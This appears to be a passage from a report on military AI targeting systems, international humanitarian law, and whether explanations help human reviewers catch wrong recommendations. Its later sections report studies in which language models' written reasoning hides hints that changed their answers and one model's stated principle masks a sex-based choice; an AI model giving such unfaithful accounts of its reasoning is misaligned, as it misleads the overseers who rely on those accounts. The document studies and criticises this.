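Those states still have to follow customary law, the unwritten rules that form when states consistently act in a certain way and accept that the law requires it. Wolf, relying on the Red Cross's study of custom, thinks the duty to verify is probably customary, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. Custom is less settled on cases of doubt. In its law of war manual, the Pentagon at first denied that custom contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised the manual to say that commanders must presume people and objects to be protected unless the information available at the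 time indicates that they are military objectives.

The revision brings American doctrine close to Article 50, but the dispute is now about what counts as "information". A defence lawyer could argue that a target recommendation is information indicating a military objective. Customary law won't settle the point soon, because it depends on what states do and accept as law, and few have said publicly whether an attacker must know a system's reasons. The Lieber Institute article observes that official statements have moved away from explainability. An American-led declaration on military AI, adopted in November 2023, calls for transparent and auditable data sources, design procedures and documentation, but never mentions explainability. In Sullivan's view, it covers the components used to build a model but not the model itself.

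### The reasonable commander

Courts ask whether a reasonable person in the commander's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have believed that the target was lawful, even if it was not. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a test of this kind in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had sniped at and shelled civilians in Sarajevo. The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations has a similar rule for civilians, who lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether a civilian is doing so must be an "honest determination" based on all the relevant facts available at the time.

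An officer who relied on a well-tested system and saw nothing suspicious could defend himself fairly well under this standard. His defence would be weaker if the film of the van unloading pipes had been one click away, because he could reasonably have seen it. The information on a screen can therefore affect what the law expects of the person looking at it. This gives armies an incentive not to display the weaknesses of a recommendation, so that their officers can plead ignorance. But an army that deliberately kept its reviewers uninformed would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible to verify its targets, as the law requires.

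A reasonable commander still needs information on which to base a judgment, and Wolf helps to show what that information might be. He separates the facts that make someone a lawful target from proxies, which are features that tend to accompany those facts. A person carrying munitions for an armed group may be a lawful target because of what he is doing, so a system that detected the munitions would have found the decisive fact. A uniform is a proxy. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and in a conventional war a uniform is very good evidence that they do.

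Lavender's reported proxies were weaker, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses. None of these makes anyone a lawful target, and each alone proves little, but a system can combine them. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 90% of people who show all ten of a system's proxies belong to the armed group, as do 70% of those who show eight.

A bare recommendation can give a reviewer some grounds for her decision. If testers have found that a system is right nine times out of ten in similar conditions, its output is evidence, much as a positive medical test is. This is why Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often a system's flags are wrong. A bare recommendation gives the reviewer very little evidence if the system is untested or she never sees the test results.

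Even when the software tests well, its reasons can help a reviewer catch a mistake about a particular person. If a reviewer learns that a man was flagged because he changed his phone and his address, the reviewer can ask whether he lost both when a bomb hit his street. The reviewer can't ask that with only the man's name and a reliability figure, which would be the same for a real militant with the same score.

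### Informants, radar and dogs

Military commanders have long acted on sources whose workings they couldn't inspect. They can't see into an informant's mind, few could explain how radar turns an echo into a dot on a screen, and no one can say exactly what a search dog smelled. If the law lets commanders rely on these sources, a rule against relying on unexplained software would need special justification.

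American criminal law has a precedent for trusting a source because of its record. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a drug-detection dog's satisfactory performance in training or certification can justify police in trusting its alert, although the defendant may challenge the evidence. Nobody has to find out what the dog noticed. But the alert justified only a search of a truck, which will show whether the dog was right, whereas a strike will usually destroy such evidence along with the target.

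An intelligence officer can ask an informant how he knows, when he last saw the weapons, who else was in the house and whether he owes the owner money. He may lie, but his answers contain details she can check, and if he invents a story he has to keep it consistent. Software that marks a target with a yellow box gives her no such details unless its designers have built a way to get them.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, replies in effect that people are opaque too, and that we trust colleagues without being able to trace how they reach their decisions. This is true, and it defeats any demand for complete transparency. It is a weaker objection to a demand for reasons, because people who can't observe each other's thoughts still ask each other why and use the answers.

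An operator can't question a radar either, but radar reports only that something of a certain size is moving in a certain direction, and a person then decides whether it is hostile. Targeting software can make more of that decision itself. A recommendation that names a man as a militant already contains most of the judgement that the law assigns to the attacker. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to treating such programs as harmless aids. They argue that systems that identify and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

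A good track record shows that a source is reliable across many cases, but not whether it is wrong in a particular case. If a system is right about 95 vans in every 100, a reviewer can't tell from that record whether the van in front of her is one of the 95 or one of the five.

This objection is good but easy to exaggerate. The reason for flagging the van, a cylinder on its roof, also counts as evidence only because cylinders on roofs have appeared with missiles in the past. In that sense a reason is a track record for a narrower group of cases. Its practical advantage is that it shows the reviewer where on the roof to look for herself.

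Track records have a further weakness in war because someone has to find out whether each target was identified correctly. A drone can film the wreckage after a strike on a column of tanks, but after a strike on a man whom the software classified as a militant, the army may have no better evidence of his membership than it had before. If it counts him as a militant because of that classification, the record will look excellent even if the software is often wrong.

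### Nathan Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood argued in a 2024 article, in effect, that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for using military AI responsibly. He thinks explanations are valuable to the engineers who design systems and to those who investigate their faults, but he doubts their value to the people who use the systems in combat.

Wood says that necessity requires a soldier to know when a weapon will and won't work, which takes training and experience, but not why. Most of his examples are weapons with clearly defined targets, such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters. His argument is convincing for these, because engineers can test whether a missile reliably finds transmitters. It is less convincing for a system that infers from phone records that a man belongs to an armed group, because the army may be unable to find out when the system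 works.

He argues that explanations may not be sufficient, because one short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the subtle factors behind an output, while a full one would overwhelm the reader. Explanations might also lead commanders to believe that anyone with general training can operate any system, or become a "check box" that makes deployment look responsible.

Wood's historical example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. He argues that opacity did not cause the disaster and that better communication between the units involved would have prevented it. However, in the account he quotes, a "poor human–machine interface" was also to blame. The crew needed the combat system's data in a form they could take in under pressure, not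 an explanation of the system. The *Vincennes* is therefore a good example against relying on explanations of a model, but not against disclosure more generally.

Wood proposes instead that we think of people as handlers of AI systems, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. Handlers don't know what goes on in a dog's head, but they have trained with it and know when it is likely to misbehave. Wood would bring the future handler in while developers are still training the system, show him its data and early mistakes, and encourage him to trick or break it. The handler would go with the system into the field and help repair and retrain it. He would also be responsible for what it did, as a dog handler is, and would have to halt a strike if he judged it unlawful.

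Some of this would improve targeting software whatever the law requires. An analyst who had watched the detection model miss tanks in snow would have known to distrust it in a Ukrainian winter. That experience would even give her a reason to doubt a particular result, because she would recognize the picture as a type the system gets wrong.

But the comparison with dogs also weakens his argument. To show what familiarity can do, Wood says he can sort his Labrador Buddy's sniffing into at least six types, including sniffing for food that Buddy thinks might be there and for food he knows is there. Wood can tell them apart because Buddy behaves differently each time and he has learned the differences. A box on a screen looks the same whether the model had strong evidence or almost none. A handler can develop a feel for the software only if its display varies with the strength of the case, which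 requires some sort of disclosure.

Wood accepts part of this. In a footnote to the 2026 article, he says that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but might also dull his intuition by giving him a false sense of security, and that only experiments with real teams can settle this. He also lists ways in which software differs from a dog. A networked system can spread one error across many platforms, and its mistakes often point to a wider fault, while a dog's tend to come from the situation. Another practical problem is that a developer can replace a model overnight, and the analyst's feel for the old one may then mislead her, whereas a dog and its handler may work together for years.

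### Confirmation from another source

The four-step argument also has a gap that is separate from these comparisons. Article 57 requires the attacker to verify the target, but it doesn't say he must check the software's reasoning. Even if verification needs grounds, they could come from somewhere else. A reviewer who sends a second drone over the road and sees men loading missiles into the van has verified the target, even if she never learns why the model flagged it. If she instead finds the film of the pipes herself, she has grounds to reject the recommendation.

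Zhou, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, wrote in 2024 that software may inform the human judgement the law requires but must not replace it, and that users must be able to understand and question its output. They suggest, as one way to do this, letting users compare the output with data from another source. Wolf similarly writes that a person can catch an error by asking whether the conclusion seems plausible given the data the system used, or by applying a test that the system did not. He doubts that anyone could retrace a complex classification in the time available.

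An additional test helps only if it bears on the question it is meant to answer. Checking that a person on Lavender's list was male could not show that he was a militant.

The second source also has to be independent of the first, and without some disclosure from the system, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether it is. Suppose a system flags a house because of one intercepted phone call. The reviewer looks up the house in another database and finds a report that it is a command post. If that report is based on the same call, she has confirmed nothing. To avoid this, she needs to know which sources the system used. A program can usually record these accurately, and listing them requires much less than explaining how the model weighed them.

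After confirming that a target is lawful, the commander must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sullivan notes in the Lieber Institute article that Germany regards abstract calculations of this advantage as impossible. A second source might confirm that a man belongs to an armed group without showing whether he commands a battalion or guards a warehouse. Without knowing what led the system to rank him highly, the commander can't tell how much weight the ranking deserves.

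Sometimes an army's only evidence against a man is a pattern in his phone records, which no drone or informant can confirm. The reviewer then has to see the records, or at least a summary of what they contain and how often people with similar records turned out to be members. If the army can't show her either one, it is hard to see how it has verified anything, and under Article 50 or the Pentagon's revised manual it should presume that the man is a civilian.

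## Showing why a person or object was flagged

Engineers have several techniques for showing a reviewer why the software flagged a van or a man, and these give quite different information. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) describe explanations of why a system produced an output, why it did not produce another, and what it would do if the facts changed. They also note that most explanations are still static, so a reviewer who has been told why the software flagged something usually can't ask what it would do if the facts were different.

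### Ways of producing a reason

For an image, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions that seem to have affected the output most. Many methods calculate how much the model's score would change if part of the picture changed slightly. Grad-CAM, one of the best known, does this with signals inside the model, for one class of object at a time. Other methods use attention weights, the numbers that set how much each patch of an image draws on the other patches in a transformer, a common type of neural network. In the van case, a heat map would show a red area on the roof. The reviewer could see from it which pixels were influential, but not whether the model responded to the cylinder's shape, its length or the shadow beside it.

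When software flags a person, the data is usually a table of records, and the explanation is a list of features with the importance of each, called feature attribution. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people understand these displays, showed participants a typical layout that listed features with their values and a bar for the importance of each, then combined the remaining features in one last entry. If a system uses hundreds of features, that last entry could account for much of a person's score.

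A system can also show the training pictures that the model rates as most similar to the van, perhaps five vehicles that analysts had labelled as missile carriers. A reviewer can compare them with the van and might notice that all five stood on desert tracks. But the selection depends on the model's measure of similarity, and the display may leave out a plumber's van that scored nearly as high.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have removed the flag, such as taking the cylinder out of the picture. It is easy to understand, and engineers can test it by editing the picture and running the model again. But one output often has several true counterfactuals, and showing only one makes the decision look simpler than it was.

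Links to source reports let the reviewer open the intercept, photograph or file cited for a recommendation. A link can mislead if the report does not support the statement attached to it, or if the report supports the statement but the model never used it. Rastogi (2026) notes in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* that researchers have built different tools to check for each problem.

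Two further options are to use a model simple enough for people to read, and to have a language model write out its reasons in prose. Written reasons are probably the easiest to add to a system like Maven, which already includes language models.

### Dividing a score among three features

The most common way to calculate feature attributions adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its members according to what each contributed. Applied to a model, the method divides the score among the features in the same way.

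A hypothetical system scores people from 0 to 100 and flags anyone above 60. A man scores 82. He belongs to a messaging group with a known militant, and he often changes his phone and his address. To find out how much each feature contributed, the software recalculates his score with some of the features replaced by values typical of the population.

| Features the model can use | Score |
|---|---|
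| None | 10 |
| Group | 34 |
| Phones | 22 |
| Addresses | 16 |
| Group and phones | 64 |
| Group and addresses | 40 |
| Phones and addresses | 40 |
| All three | 82 |

A feature's contribution depends on which features the model already has. The messaging group adds 24 points if it comes first (from 10 to 34) but 42 if it comes last (from 40 to 82). Shapley's method averages the contribution over all six possible orders.

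| Order in which the features are added | Group | Phones | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, phones, addresses | 24 | 30 | 18 |
| Group, addresses, phones | 24 | 42 | 6 |
| Phones, group, addresses | 42 | 12 | 18 |
| Phones, addresses, group | 42 | 12 | 18 |
| Addresses, group, phones | 24 | 42 | 6 |
| Addresses, phones, group | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 33 | 27 | 12 |

The three values add up to 72, exactly the distance from the starting score of 10 to the man's 82. The general formula does the same averaging without listing the orders:

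φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, S runs through every set of the other features, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. For the messaging group this gives ⅓ × 24 + ⅙ × 42 + ⅙ × 24 + ⅓ × 42 = 33. Three features need eight scores, but thirty would need more than a billion, so working systems usually estimate the values from a sample of these sets or use the model's structure to shorten the calculation.

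The first table also gives the counterfactuals. Removing either the messaging group or the phone changes would lower the man's score to 40 and remove the flag. Without the address changes, he would still score 64 and stay on the list.

### What the three bars leave out

The arithmetic is correct, and the bars accurately show how this model reached 82, but a reviewer who saw them would still know very little about whether the man is a militant.

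The model learned its weights from people whom someone had already labelled. Suppose the analysts who prepared the data counted everybody on the payroll of a ministry run by the armed group, including clerks and ambulance drivers. The model would have learned to recognise ministry employees, and the bars for a clerk would look like the bars for a fighter. The bars could not show this problem, because they represent the model's inputs and the label is what it predicts. A reviewer would need a separate note on who applied the labels, what definition they used, and how many labels had been checked.

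The bars also don't show that a feature may be innocent in context, as when a man changes his address and phone because he has lost his home. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, gives the example of a war correspondent, who may visit the same places and speak to the same people as enemy fighters for work. An American data-analysis system called SKYNET gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to al-Qaeda based on his location and phone use, and ranked him above many actual members. Holland Michel adds that counting calls between two phones is straightforward, but treating them as a link between two people assumes that each phone has only one user.

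Finally, the bars depend on whom the software compares the man with. The starting score of 10 came from the whole population. If the software instead compares him with people in a displacement camp who have all changed phone and address as often as he has, hiding those two features changes nothing, because the typical values match his own. The score then starts at 40, the messaging group accounts for the remaining 42 points, and phones and addresses get zero. The man, the model and the final score are the same, and both explanations are mathematically correct. The second is more useful to a reviewer working in that camp, but she would see it only if a designer had chosen that comparison.

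### What makes an explanation faithful

The Shapley values describe the invented model accurately, but many explanations are inaccurate, and some of those still convince people. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

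*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four conditions. It defines them for the reasoning that language models print before an answer, but they also apply to the van example.

- **Causal relevance.** Each stated reason has to matter. If the model would have flagged the van with an empty roof, the cylinder did no work.
- **Causal dependence.** The output has to follow from the stated reasons and not from something else, such as an earlier analyst's label in the file.
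- **Completeness.** The explanation has to include every factor that made a critical difference, so it can't mention the cylinder and leave out the dirt track if the model needed both.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning has to be correct. Barez and colleagues concede that this is not strictly necessary, since a true account of a model that reasons badly will contain bad reasoning.

Researchers have no correct explanation of a neural network's output to compare against, so they test explanations indirectly. A common test for heat maps is deletion, in which researchers remove parts of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall much faster than when they remove parts at random.

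Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a model that classifies breast scans. They measured the area under the confidence curve, which is lower when confidence falls faster. When they blocked patches inside the model's calculations, random removal scored 0.512 and the two best heat-map methods 0.336. When they painted the patches black instead, random removal scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, so the test could barely distinguish a good map from chance. This is probably because scans with black squares are unlike any in the training data, so the model's confidence collapses whichever patches are missing.

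The order of the two leading methods also depended on how the researchers removed patches. On a scan with a malignant tumour, all the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the tumour, so a radiologist judging by eye would have approved of them all, although their deletion scores differed widely. The study used one model, which was right only 57 percent of the time, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere, but its finding that the ranking depends on the test is harder to dismiss. A rule that required only "validated" heat maps would let a contractor choose a test that its method passes.

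### Sanity checks on heat maps

Some methods fail a more basic test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues, 2018). Everything a model has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so scrambling them ought to change a heat map that explains the model. In a second check, researchers train the same kind of model on pictures with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn any real connection between picture and label, and see whether its heat maps differ from those of the properly trained model.

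*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that the checks showed some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Their maps can look sensible because they trace the outlines of objects, like an edge detector. In the van case, such a method would draw a crisp outline around the cylinder whether the model had responded to the cylinder, the track or nothing in particular.

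Later work has made the checks look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task the model was trained for, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on a redesigned task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both checks to object detectors, the type of model that draws boxes like Maven's. Targeting software should not show reviewers maps from a method that fails on the detector the army uses, though passing shows only that a method's maps are related to the model.

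Systems that identify people by their contacts have a similar problem. Their models analyse networks, and an explanation highlights the links that supposedly mattered. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested whether removing the highlighted links affected the output more than removing random links. It found a consistent difference for only a few of the modelling methods it tested.

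### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also disputed the belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful features. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a few rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary risk score.

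Her argument applies well to software that scores people from records. The invented system could be printed as a score sheet that starts at 10 points and adds 24 for the messaging group, 12 for phone changes and 6 for address changes, then another 18 for the group and phone changes together and 12 for phone and address changes together. The sheet is the whole model, and the total is 82. It is also more informative than the bars, which split the last 12 points between phones and addresses. A reviewer with the sheet can see that the model gives extra points for phone and address changes together, a combination that displacement produces.

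An army might object that an enemy who got hold of the score sheet would learn which habits to drop. That is a real drawback, though enemy soldiers can guess that changing phones attracts attention. A readable score sheet will still flag clerks if it was fitted to a list of ministry employees, because making it readable doesn't correct the labels.

The case is weaker for images, because no short list of rules about pixels will recognise a missile carrier. Researchers have tried building the explanation into the network instead. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to let people read how much each patch of the image contributed. Its maps of these contributions changed substantially when the researchers scrambled the network's parameters. Since 2019, most of the field has moved away from this approach and towards large language models, whose workings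 nobody can read and which generate their own explanations in fluent prose.

### Reasons written by a language model

Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers often test whether it is faithful by asking a question twice, the second time with a note that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note.

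In the best-known study, Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. Among 10,276 answers that a hint had changed, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent, with rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost double its earlier figure, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how the hints are worded and how the answers are judged.

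The type of hint made a large difference. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 35.5 percent of cases when it was a claim that the model had given the answer before, and in 53.9 percent when it was an expert's supposed opinion. These influences matter most in a chain of targeting decisions, where a label from an earlier screen or a senior officer's hunch may already be in the file. The figure for experts is uncertain, because a second method, which counted any response containing certain key phrases as an acknowledgement, put it at 97.3 percent. Young's main method counted only reasoning that presented the hint as something the answer depended on. The models probably often mentioned the expert but gave other grounds for agreeing, which would mislead a reviewer nearly as much as not mentioning the expert at all.

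Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user normally sees. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A targeting screen that showed only the final answer could therefore omit an influence that the model had recorded in its reasoning.

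Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since no readable text can list everything that affected a computation. They applied other tests to reasoning that the hint test had classed as unfaithful, such as replacing it with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of this reasoning passed. When they sampled a model many times, the chance that at least one answer would mention the hint rose to about 90 percent in some settings, but it hardly changed for hints hidden in formatting. The distinction is fair, but it is less useful to a reviewer, who reads one rationale and needs to know whether it omits the deciding factor.

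The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models a few attributes of a person and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. They also posed some moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. So a model explaining its own answer has an advantage over a chatbot that writes a rationale for a flag raised by a separate vision model.

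Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A reviewer who read the first explanation would have believed the model was following a rule about inaction.

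The test Mayne and colleagues used gives an average over many cases, but a reviewer has to judge a single case. Rastogi tried a test closer to the reviewer's task. When a model rejected an option because some fact was missing from its description, he inserted a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. In one of his three experiments, this changed the choice more often than inserting an irrelevant sentence in the same place, but the other two did not confirm the result, and all the models were small. His finding that about 32 percent of the specific complaints were plainly false may be more useful to reviewers. In those cases, the description did contain the fact that the model had called missing. Anyone could have found the error by checking the description, which is a good argument for linking every claim in a rationale to its source.

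Asking the model to explain its mistakes doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which texts a teenager had written, then explained their reasoning after learning the correct answers. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. It had also been the least accurate and most confident of the six in the blind sessions.

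### The model's reasons, the evidence and the law

An explanation can be perfectly faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the model reached its recommendation, even when the recommendation is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning is and whether its answer is correct. A single panel headed "reasons for recommendation" can therefore mix together why the model flagged the target, what evidence there is about the target, and whether that evidence makes the target lawful.

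The model flagged the van because of a long cylinder on its roof. Evidence about the van itself is whatever would help show whether the cylinder is a missile, whether or not the model used it. Holland Michel recalls a 2008 air strike in Gaza that killed civilians after decision-makers mistook their oxygen tanks for rockets. An accurate report that the system had responded to long metal cylinders would not have helped, because the mistake was about what the cylinders were.

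Even when the software identifies a person or object correctly, an attack may be illegal. The system can be right that a man is an enemy soldier, but attacking him is illegal if he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. It can also be right that a man has a gun, but he may be a police officer, who may not be a lawful target. In its comments on Holland Michel's report, the Red Cross says that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all the available information. If a panel goes straight from "carrying a weapon, high confidence" to "valid military target", the reviewer is more likely to treat her legal judgement as another measurement.

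The reviewer mainly needs the evidence. If the drone's video is sharp enough for her to check the cylinder herself, a heat map that draws her attention to the roof is equally useful whether or not it accurately shows what led the software to flag the target.

The model's reasons matter much more when the video is too blurred for the reviewer to judge the van herself. She then has little to go on except the flag, and its value depends on what the model responded to. If it responded to the cylinder, the flag is weak evidence about the van. If it responded to the dirt track because the launchers in its training pictures stood on dirt tracks, the flag is almost no evidence about the van, and she should set it aside. A heat map that outlined the cylinder in both cases would hide this difference. The less a reviewer can check for herself, the more faithful the explanation has to be, but neither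 Gillibrand's bill nor Kelly's requires it to be faithful.

People flagged from their phone records are the hardest case, because the model's reasons and the evidence are largely the same records, so a bar chart of Shapley values only summarises that evidence. The reviewer would need to see the records, how often such records have correctly identified militants, and the definition of "militant" that the labellers used. She would still have to decide whether the man's role in the armed group makes him a lawful target.

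## Whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations

Supporters of disclosure requirements hope that reviewers who can see a system's reasons will reject more of its wrong recommendations. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, mostly with online workers and sometimes with doctors. The results look contradictory at first, partly because many of the experiments report only people's overall accuracy, which can rise even when they catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

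### Better detection and greater acceptance

Suppose targeting software sends a team of reviewers 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. With a basic screen, the reviewers reject 12 of the wrong recommendations and 16 of the right ones. The army then adds explanations to the screen, and on a similar batch the reviewers reject 8 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, rises from 76 to 80 percent, so the army could report that explanations helped. But the reviewers now approve 12 wrong targets instead of 8, which lowers the catch rate from 60 to 40 percent. Accuracy still rises because the false rejection rate, the share of right recommendations that reviewers reject, falls from 20 to 10 percent, and right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one. The reviewers have become readier to accept whatever the system recommends,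 and approving all 100 recommendations without reading them would also have produced 80 percent accuracy.

| | Basic screen | With explanations | If explanations improved detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 80) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 80% | 88% |
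| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.03 | 2.12 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to people. The theory assumes that each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look odd. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). A d′ of zero means that the reviewer can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The response criterion, c, measures how much suspicion the reviewer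 needs before rejecting a recommendation.

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 60 percent becomes 0.253 and 20 percent becomes −0.842. With the basic screen, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10. With explanations, it is −0.253 − (−1.282), or about 1.03. With only 20 wrong recommendations, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The criterion moved much more, from 0.29 to 0.77, so reviewers who saw explanations needed much more suspicion before rejecting a recommendation.

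The effect of that shift depends partly on how often the system is wrong. If half of the recommendations were wrong and the reviewers kept the same catch and false rejection rates, the explanations would lower accuracy from 70 to 65 percent. The break-even point is one wrong recommendation in three. An experiment in which the software is nearly always right will therefore tend to make explanations look good.

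Accuracy also counts the two kinds of mistake equally. In the example, people who see explanations approve eight more real targets and four more wrong ones, so the explanations do more harm than good if approving a wrong target is more than twice as bad as missing a real one. Most people would say that killing a civilian is much more than twice as bad.

### Experiments that can't answer the question

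Some studies measure only whether people accept a recommendation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* bases the claim in its title on an experiment in which the advice was always correct. Anything that persuaded people to take the advice would therefore have raised their accuracy, and the experiment could not test whether explanations help people catch mistakes. The paper acknowledges this limit and recommends testing wrong advice in future.

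*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed early experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI had been considerably better at the task than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often, including blind trust, would have improved their scores.

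Other studies ask people what they think of explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it examined (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. The study it considered most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people, who were not medical experts, to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. A defence contractor could use similar results to show that reviewers like its explanation panel, even if the panel made them miss more errors.

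### Beer reviews and law school questions

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly would not work well. They recruited 1,626 online workers, about 100 for each version of each task. In two of the three tasks, workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84 percent of the time. The third used logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65 percent of the time. On the review tasks, workers earned a bonus only if they scored above 90 percent, which they could not do by copying the AI.

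All the workers who had help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentence that counted most towards the answer. For the law questions, it was a short written argument.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence and 88 percent for people who also saw highlighted words. Bansal and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the AI was right. As in the worked example, explaining the AI's answer on the beer reviews and law questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

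Some versions of the experiment tested the common objection that the explanations were bad by having a person write the arguments or choose the highlights. These explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either. On the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a plausible supporting argument for every choice, including the wrong ones, so people who saw a wrong answer also saw a good case for it. A language model inside a targeting system could easily write plausible arguments for wrong recommendations too.

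The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw its explanation did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because people working alone got most of those cases right. After seeing several obvious mistakes, participants may have learned to trust the AI less. If so, the explanations did no harm there because people could already judge the cases for themselves.

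The researchers also tried a version that explained the AI's answer and, when the AI was unsure, the alternative as well. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. One reason may be that a person who doubts the AI's answer to a law question still has to choose among three others. Someone reviewing a target has an easier task, because she can reject the recommendation without knowing what the van really is.

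### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Experiments have also raised problems for Cynthia Rudin's advice to use a model people can read instead of explaining one they can't. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 online workers to estimate the prices of New York apartments, and gave almost all the workers a model to help. In the first of four experiments, some workers saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either these two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and nearly all the predictions were identical across versions of the model.

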